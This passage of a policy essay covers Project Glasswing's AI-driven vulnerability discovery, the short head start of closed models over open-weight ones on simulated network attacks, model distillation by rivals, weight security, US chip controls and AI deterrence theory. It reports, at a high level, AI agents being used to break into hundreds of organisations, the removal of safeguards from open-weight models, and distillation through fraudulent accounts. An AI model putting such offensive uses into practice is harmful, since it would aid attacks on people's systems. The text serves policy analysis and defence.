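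### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not release the model, but gave access to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. This was meant to give them time to fix their programs before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million of free use of the model.

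The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in widely used video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Flaws like these had posed little risk in practice because people were unlikely to find them. Once one model could find them, others would eventually be able to as well.

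By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, was harder to repair because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with the model, which flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Outside security firms checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but judged only 1,094 to be serious. By that date Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75.

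Anthropic pointed out that most of the 90-day period was still to come and that it had probably missed some patches. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but the company acknowledged that some maintainers had so many reports to deal with that they asked it to slow down.

Later counts include flaws of every severity, so they are not comparable with the 530 and 75. The table instead compares the November figures from Anthropic (2026) with the matching May figures, which Alan Coopersmith posted to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

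| Open-source vulnerabilities, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one tripled. At least 967 of the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May still had no known patch more than five months later, well past the 90 days, even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that group. At the average pace between the two dates, about three patches a day, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog. The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check and some are probably mistaken.

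Many other flaws had not reached maintainers. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 of these, mostly because it had too few people to write the reports. The remaining 4,000 or so were therefore secret, but nobody was repairing them. Keeping a flaw secret has no benefit without a repair under way, and the chance that an attacker finds it grows every week.

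Companies that repair their own code, and so do not have to persuade a volunteer to read a report, fixed vulnerabilities much faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that uses a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks.

### Doubts about the figures

In June, Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2017 rediscovery estimate, called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). He found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, suspected that something was wrong with the data, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details.

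Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws. To commit itself to each finding without revealing it, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. The published entry does not name the affected project until the disclosure period ends.

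Anthropic's totals are harder to defend. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) compared the company's September counts. Anthropic's summary page gave 421 patched flaws, while its detailed list showed 202 fixed and 245 withdrawn. Among flaws that maintainers also rated, Claude had rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, and the maintainers agreed on only 51.3 percent. Garrity still considered such tools extremely valuable for finding vulnerabilities. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is direct evidence of rediscovery. The true number is probably higher, because the details of most findings were still secret.

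A sharper challenge to Glasswing is that other models might already have been able to find the same flaws, in which case withholding Mythos Preview protected little. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells a competing system, describes testing this soon after the announcement. He gave eight small or cheap models the piece of FreeBSD, another operating system, in which Mythos Preview had found one of its most prominent flaws. All eight spotted the flaw. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one model fully explained it.

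However, Fort had already picked out the right piece of code, which a real search has to find among hundreds of thousands of files. Most of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired version. He ran six models three times each on the repaired code, and only one was right every time. *Needles and haystacks*, from another security company, Semgrep, reports that none of several models found the flaw when given the whole file instead of the relevant piece. AISLE then built a simple program that uses small models to scan an entire codebase. According to AISLE's *System Over Model*, the program repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed.

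Together, the tests suggest that a skilled team could already find some of these flaws with cheap models, though it would also get many false alarms. False alarms are a serious burden for a volunteer maintainer but matter less to an attacker, who can try each candidate in private and needs only one that works. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore kept attackers from an easy way to find the flaws, but some attackers could still find some of them with cheap models and more work.

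### How long the head start lasted

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would release a model with similar hacking abilities in six to eighteen months, but this happened in about three weeks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which no model had completed before Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two.

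That comparison made the two models look closer than they were. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, and AISI found it also completed a second attack, which GPT-5.5 did not. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, judged the newer version well ahead at developing attacks. These findings count against Schneier's view that Mythos was no better than other models, although carrying out an attack is a different skill from finding a flaw.

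Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, two months after the announcement, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). CAISI (2026), the US government's counterpart to AISI, reports that by late July four closed models that anyone could use had completed AISI's 32-step attack in tests with their safeguards switched off.

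Safeguards can stop people who have access to a capable model from using it to attack. A company that runs its own model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban customers. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, because users can run it on their own computers and strip out its safeguards. Defenders therefore keep their head start only until a capable open-weight model appears.

In July, AISI measured that interval in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by matching each leading open-weight model with the closed model closest to it in performance and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed model of February on 70 short tasks, and about as well as one from the previous November on simulated network attacks. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten for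 open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI warned that the result could not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview had made.

In July, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. In November, Moonshot released the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as June's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts on the easiest network and Mythos 5 in two, and that each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

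Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot says it deliberately reduced the model's ability to write attacks before releasing the weights. The model still refused none of AISI's tasks. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the scores are weak evidence about attacks on well-protected companies. They do show that the lag stayed at roughly five months through one of the largest jumps in capability AISI has recorded.

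Compared with an unrestricted release in April, withholding Mythos Preview kept similar hacking ability out of general, unsupervised use for about seven months. The lead over other companies' closed models was much shorter. A few people also reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview without permission in April.

### Six hours early

The PHP emergency of October 2026 tested secrecy that had to last only a few days. About 70 percent of websites use PHP, a programming language. Researchers working with AI models found two critical flaws in it that could let an attacker take over the computer running a website. They told PHP's maintainers, who prepared a patch and planned to release it before announcing the flaws.

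*The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dan Lorenc, whose company supplies ready-built open-source software. On a Friday, one of the original researchers told Lorenc's team that something was coming in PHP, and the team found the flaw on its own that night. The following week, the secret got out more than six hours before the planned release. Lorenc had decided to ship repaired copies early, and he apologised to the maintainers for adding to their stress.

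Lorenc's team needed one night because it knew which program to search. Flerov made the same kind of inference but could only conclude that a bomb project existed, whereas a team with a capable model could use a hint to find the secret itself. An r estimated from people searching at random does not apply once someone has a hint. For a flaw that AI can find, the name of the affected program may be the most important thing to hide, so it makes sense that Anthropic leaves project names off its public list.

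Attackers were nearly as quick. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, cite Amazon's finding that attempts to use the PHP flaws reached its decoy servers, which it runs to catch attackers, 12 hours before the patch came out. Working attacks followed within three days. Ezra and Zhang write for an investment firm, but Amazon made the observations.

The secrecy probably still helped, because the maintainers had already written a patch when the news broke. If the researchers had published the flaws as soon as they found them, every site would have been exposed while the maintainers wrote the patch.

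Two months earlier, at the end of August, one person directed several hundred AI agents at software that schools and offices use to manage printers, exploiting two flaws that had been public for four days. Ezra and Zhang report that the agents reached their first victim in under four hours and broke into 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The attacker used a cheap open-weight model. Most schools take far longer than four days to install an update, so the usual 45-day delay between releasing a patch and publishing full details of the flaw would not have protected them from an attacker who had worked out the flaw from the patch.

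### When publication helps defenders more

The PHP maintainers wanted secrecy to end as soon as the patch was ready, but a centrifuge designer of the 1960s had no such moment to wait for. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what makes the difference. Publishing dangerous knowledge helps attackers only if they would not have got it anyway and are able to use it. It helps defenders more when several further conditions hold:

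- they did not already know about the danger;
- publication brings more people to work on a solution;
- an effective solution exists;
- the solution is cheap and easy to spread to everyone who needs it.

Publication most helps attackers of middling ability, because the least capable cannot use the knowledge and the most capable would have found it themselves. A ready-made tool also helps less capable attackers, so researchers can sometimes publish a result safely if they withhold the code.

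Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Attackers may well find the flaw on their own, a patch removes it completely, and many programs update themselves. Nuclear knowledge meets almost none of them, since a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better shelter. Master-key locks fall in between. In 2003 the cryptographer Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and its lock, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. In Blaze's field, publishing a flaw leads to a patch, but here the only complete remedy was for building owners to give up master keys, and new locks have to be installed by hand.

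Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI research would often resemble the locks, because much AI misuse exploits social habits that can't be patched, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. In 2019 criminals imitated a chief executive's voice to obtain a payment. The same year OpenAI released its text-writing model GPT-2 in stages over several months, an idea it borrowed from software disclosure. Two master's students built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. The comparison with software was weak in any case, because nobody could have finished a patch for convincing fake text in those months.

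Shevlane and Dafoe recommended that researchers ask which rule they would want the whole field to follow. Researchers often argue that their own silence would achieve nothing because a rival will soon publish the same thing. But if all the leading laboratories hold back, together they can cause a delay that no single laboratory could. This works only while no other laboratory can do the research.

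Project Glasswing weakens the best example on their list. A single flaw can still be patched quickly and completely, but thousands arrived at once, and the number of people who could repair them hardly changed. If a finder published 4,000 unpatched flaws on schedule, attackers with AI could exploit them faster than volunteers could fix them. If the finder stayed silent, maintainers would have no deadline and others would keep finding the flaws. More repair workers, or AI that writes reliable patches, would help in both cases. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) promises to shift its support steadily from finding vulnerabilities to reporting and fixing them.

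### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, coined the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and when almost anyone can have one. The first developer to reach an ability spends heavily, but the cost of matching it falls quickly, so she expected attempts to keep it from others permanently to fail or to require drastic controls. She argued that the leading companies can still give notice of what is coming, and that governments and companies should use the buffer to build defences.

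The formula exp(−rD) describes secrets that can leak on any day, but the buffer ends when open-weight models catch up, which has so far happened after a fairly regular interval. If the lag is four to seven months, a defence that takes three months to build will almost always be ready in time, while one that takes two years almost never will. Better secrecy about the leading model would do little to change this, because rivals catch up mostly through their own work, although theft and imitation can shorten the lag.

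Seven months was enough for Mozilla to repair hundreds of flaws in Firefox. It was too short for most of the volunteers Anthropic contacted, and far too short to replace the encryption that the unpublished findings of 2026 put in doubt. Toner's approach therefore works well for defences that can be built quickly. Work on slower defences has to begin before the first dangerous model exists, based on a forecast, as Britain's radar programme did five years before the Battle of Britain.

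To use the buffer, a developer must also share the model with defenders, and each new user is another possible leak. In the spring the White House reportedly urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic added about 150 in June, in more than 15 countries and in fields such as water, power and health care. The same month, Martin notes, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from its Mythos models. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, called for wider access. The Irish Times reported that their open letter said AI companies should provide their best models to hospitals and infrastructure operators during the "defenders' window".

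The companies had the better argument. Rivals were months behind regardless of what Anthropic did, so a slightly higher risk of a leak mattered little, while a hospital that never got the model got no benefit from the delay. But the model alone would not have helped much at a hospital with no one to run it. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report that cyberattack responders were already strained by late October.

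Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs of network activity, none of which depends on patching a particular flaw in time. Organisations could have adopted all of these defences years before Mythos Preview. They will need them again soon, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. Two of those closed models, both from OpenAI, have already broken into the hardest of AISI's new simulated networks, which Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro failed to do.

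## Guarding AI models, methods and chips from rivals

How long defenders keep their head start depends partly on how well the leading AI companies guard their models' weights and behaviour, their training methods, and their chips. Enigma and the Japanese oxygen torpedo stayed secret for years largely because their owners could use them without revealing much. Companies can also use weights without revealing much, since customers see only a model's answers while the weights stay on the company's computers. But companies can't sell a model without letting customers observe its behaviour.

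### Weights

B was four years for the Soviet bomb, but it is close to zero for a thief who copies a model's weights and has the computers to run them. Guards have one advantage over those at Los Alamos, which is that a large model's weights are too much data to memorise or photograph. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fill two terabytes. Companies can limit how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights, which slows a thief and gives someone time to notice.

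In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five levels of security by the attackers each should stop. The lowest level stops amateurs, the middle one stops criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and the highest stops the most capable states even when they make the theft a priority. They thought companies could not reach the highest level without government help. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers, but did not promise to stop a determined state.

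The best-known leaks of AI models happened after developers shared them with outsiders. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that the French company had supplied for early testing. OpenAI never shared the weights of GPT-4, and they apparently never became public while the model was in use. But a theft is harder to notice if the weights are never published, and a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep that secret, as Britain did when it broke Enigma.

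The harm from a stolen AI model depends on who steals it. A rival developer would probably save only months, because open-weight models have lately trailed the leading models by just four to seven months and a stolen copy soon falls behind newer ones. A criminal who needs one particular ability can keep using an old model, much as an old centrifuge can still make bomb material.

### Training methods

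Training methods include how to choose data, reward good answers, and keep thousands of chips working together. Researchers take this knowledge with them when they change jobs, and California, where several leading American laboratories are based, does not enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. Some employees also take information illegally. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, spent about a year copying confidential files on the company's AI computing systems, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

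Rivals can also find a method for themselves. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that worked through a problem at length before answering. The company hid most of that reasoning from users and did not publish how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests, and published its weights and a paper explaining the method. Everyone already knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, just as everyone knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could be built.

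Finding a method often takes little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. No government could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important help much more at large scale. A rival can therefore find a method with little computing power but may need a great deal to learn whether it is worth using.

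A leading company's most valuable knowledge about methods may be which ones worked in its large experiments. Smyth's book gave Soviet managers the same kind of knowledge. A short list of successful methods is also much easier to pass on than the tacit knowledge of a team that has trained many models. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the best models. That is far fewer than worked on the Manhattan Project, but most of them know much more about the work as a whole than a Manhattan Project worker did.

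### Imitating a model from its answers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, records the replies, and trains its own model to reply in the same way. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can also distill someone else's model without access to its weights.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach, so no single account need have looked unusual. Anthropic warned that models copied this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. OpenAI also accused Moonshot in September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses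 top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

The same month, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies. It describes a grey market of "transfer stations", resellers that hide a customer's location and pass requests on to American models. When a developer blocks one route, automated software switches to another. The agencies said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was released to the public on 9 June, and British testers were already examining Kimi K3 in July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot was using Fable 5's data to train a competing model within weeks of Fable 5's release.

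There is good evidence of large-scale copying, but the agencies' claim that it forms the "critical core" of Chinese AI development is much less certain. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and another model, although GPT-5 came out seven months after R1 and so could at most have helped with later versions. Anthropic eventually attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of these disclosures measures how much imitation contributes to China's AI sector. DeepSeek has also published training methods that researchers elsewhere adopted, which a company that only copied could not have done.

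The agencies advised American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Honest customers wrongly suspected of copying would also receive altered answers. Even if companies detected every copier, a developer could still buy other people's conversations with a model from third parties. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls this route elusive and reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Refusing to release a model prevents most imitation, but it gives up the income from the model and most of its benefit to defenders.

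### American chip controls

Chips are the part of AI most like nuclear material. They are physical objects, very few companies can make the best ones, and a rival cannot produce them just by knowing how they work. The US government has restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed direction several times.

| Date | Change in American rules |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Plan to license advanced chips worldwide, along with the weights of some closed models |
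| May 2025 | The government announces that it will not enforce the January plan |
| January 2026 | Officials review certain chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal |
| May 2026 | Guidance confirms that companies with headquarters in China need licences wherever they operate |
| November 2026 | Controls extend to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to such companies |

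The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the January 2025 plan in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A year later, the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy but required independent testing of the chips and capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States. Guidance issued in May 2026 covers the foreign branches of Chinese companies (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

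The rule that took effect on 19 November is aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Such a company could train a model over the internet on chips in Malaysia without importing any. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese-headquartered companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. Data centres that already rent out more than the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The limit is nearly a hundred times the computing power researchers needed for half of the innovations Scher discusses, so the rule should hinder the training of large models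 far more than the search for new methods.

Chips had been reaching China in large numbers despite the controls. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs records often disagree, but a gap that large is consistent with smuggling. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be about a million chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Megaspeed, a Singapore company,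 bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

If Grunewald is right, perfect enforcement would cut Chinese computing power almost in half. If the computing power available to Chinese laboratories doubles every six months, losing half of it would set them back six months. They would stay six months behind their previous path if growth continued at the old rate, and fall further behind every year if growth also slowed. Better methods or more imitation would shorten the delay, since a model's quality depends on more than computing power.

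China cannot easily replace the lost chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing power and thought it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Controls on chip-making equipment are a main reason. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected slower growth in its cloud business until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could be up to nine months. It is too early to see this gap in the models, because laboratories train them months before release. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in the same month as the new rule and matched a leading American model from June at hacking.

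The controls will also work only if the government keeps enforcing them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between enforcing them strictly and using them as a concession in negotiations with China, and predicts a mixture. A control that officials may bargain away next year still encourages China to invest in its own chips, but it delays China less than a lasting one would.

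### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but lets foreigners use them through websites and apps. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licences for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that exporters must register sales of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

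The draft protects weights and methods but does nothing to prevent imitation, since anyone who can use a model through a website can record its answers. Its largest effect might be on open-weight models. If officials began refusing licences for the most capable ones, Chinese companies would stop giving them away, and defenders elsewhere would have more time to prepare. However, the promise of simpler licences suggests that refusals are less likely. The American government removed its own unenforced control on model weights in the November chip rule, a month after China proposed one.

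### Evidence that METR could not publish

Guarding methods from competitors can also keep the public from checking how dangerous the research is. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR saw internal data on training and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast). It also estimated that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

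Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. According to the report, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to report that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. Outsiders would need that analysis to judge how long the acceleration could continue.

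Anthropic's reason is believable, because results from large experiments are what a smaller competitor most lacks. But readers have to take METR's word for its reasoning, and METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The findings also matter for Anthropic's safety rules. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

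Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A smaller step would be to give the full report to a few government specialists who must keep it confidential. They could check METR's reasoning without informing Anthropic's competitors, though a few more people might leak the report. Congress reached a similar arrangement for the costs of the B-2 bomber, but only after years in which almost none of its members knew them.

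### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival governments also want to know how fast AI research is accelerating, because they may fear being overtaken. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and missile submarines designed to stay hidden for decades might no longer be safe. A state that expected its own deterrent to become vulnerable in this way would have a motive to stop the research.

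In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on that motive. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. If one state tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, its rivals would fear either domination or an AI that nobody controlled. They would sabotage the project, first through spying and covert tampering, then, if necessary, through cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres. Because each state expects such an attack, it does not try to build superintelligence. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, though in Snyder's terms it is deterrence by denial.

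Rivals can deter a project only if they notice it. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but it looks much the same whether it is serving customers or training a dangerous model. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that a state watching buildings and chips could miss a breakthrough in methods. Scher's figures support this, since chips are the only part of AI research that takes up noticeable space, and a lot of research needs very few of them.

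The states would also need to agree on what level of AI development goes too far. METR had unusually good access to a cooperative company and could still conclude only that the company might have crossed a threshold it had written for itself, and a foreign intelligence service would know less. Pruet and colleagues found that none of the senior national security experts they interviewed was confident of predicting AI's effects, and they list how much computing power is needed to reach important abilities as an open question.

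False alarms would make an unclear threshold dangerous. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has crossed the threshold, and that spies would report a crossing 80 percent of the time if it had and 10 percent of the time if it hadn't. The chance that a report is true is then 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30 percent. A government that attacked whenever it received such a report would be wrong more than twice as often as it was right, and its target might have nuclear weapons.

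Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). In its favour, a threat need not be certain to work, since a government that thinks sabotage fairly likely may prefer a slower project that frightens its rivals less. But this supports making AI projects easier to observe, and the original proposal also recommends more openness between states. Scher lists 28 ways to check whether a country is keeping to limits on AI research, including protected channels for whistleblowers and inspectors stationed inside companies, though some are not ready for use. Without such measures, the theory plausibly describes what a frightened government might do but gives little reason to expect it to stay calm.

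### Preventing the spread or preparing for it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists by tracking chips and securing weights. Opponents of this non-proliferation approach would rather make society resilient to capable AI that many people can use. Toner's "adaptation buffer" is one version of this idea. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think non-proliferation would be very hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on a few companies, whose failure would affect everybody at once.

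Much of the disagreement depends on how much computing power a given harm requires. Chip controls limit how many copies of a model a rival can run and how large its next model can be, but they can hardly stop anyone from running a single copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro's attacks on simulated networks cost so little that no chip control will make them too expensive for criminals. Defenders should therefore prepare for whatever a few copies of an open-weight model can do. A government that wants a million copies doing weapons research, however, needs many chips, so the controls can still hinder it.

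The case for resilience is weakest where a defence would take years to build. Users can install a patch in weeks, but a hospital system cannot prepare for an artificial epidemic that quickly. Delay is worth more in such cases, even if it lasts only months, because it postpones the harm itself. Non-proliferation is hardest to justify where the controls would have to be permanent, since every known way of guarding methods and behaviour has let them leak within months.

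### The Baruch Plan and the nuclear comparison

Arguments for controlling AI often rely on nuclear history, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is led by private companies, and is harder to detect than a nuclear programme. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful despite such differences, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are reasonable grounds for studying nuclear history, but they give no reason to think that a nuclear policy would work for AI. Most of the works reviewed found lessons in the nuclear case, which is unsurprising because Hatz selected works that set out to draw them.

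Even chips differ from uranium, because AI has no equivalent of a critical mass. A state with half the uranium needed for a bomb has no bomb, while a laboratory with half the chips can still train a somewhat weaker model, or the same model more slowly. Smuggling is therefore less disastrous for chip controls than for nuclear controls, but chip controls can't draw a clear line between states that have dangerous AI and states that do not.

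The most ambitious nuclear precedent is the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It abstained when the plan came to a vote that December, and the plan went no further.

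Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied this failure in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). In Hatz's summary, they blame the early Cold War, concern about sovereignty, American domestic politics and excessive secrecy. They argue that secrecy made it harder for officials to think the problem through and for governments to trust one another. They also stress that for a few years after 1944 leading figures seriously considered giving up the American monopoly, an idea that would have seemed naive at almost any other time.

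By then, secrecy also gave the United States little to bargain with. The plan offered to share nuclear knowledge in stages, but Soviet spies had already delivered the bomb's design. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States kept its bombs. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China would probably take a similar view of an agreement that froze each country's share of AI chips.

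Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord draws a different lesson from the spies. Ord rejects the proposal to leave most work on AI safety until just before a project builds very powerful AI, when researchers would know what they are dealing with. He argues that even security as strict as that at Los Alamos would let the main ideas out, so rivals would be close behind and there would be little time for safety. The months-long gap between American and Chinese models supports that view, and any acceleration of the kind METR found would leave even less time.

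Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the failure of the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and each gained from stopping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. They think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance would be.
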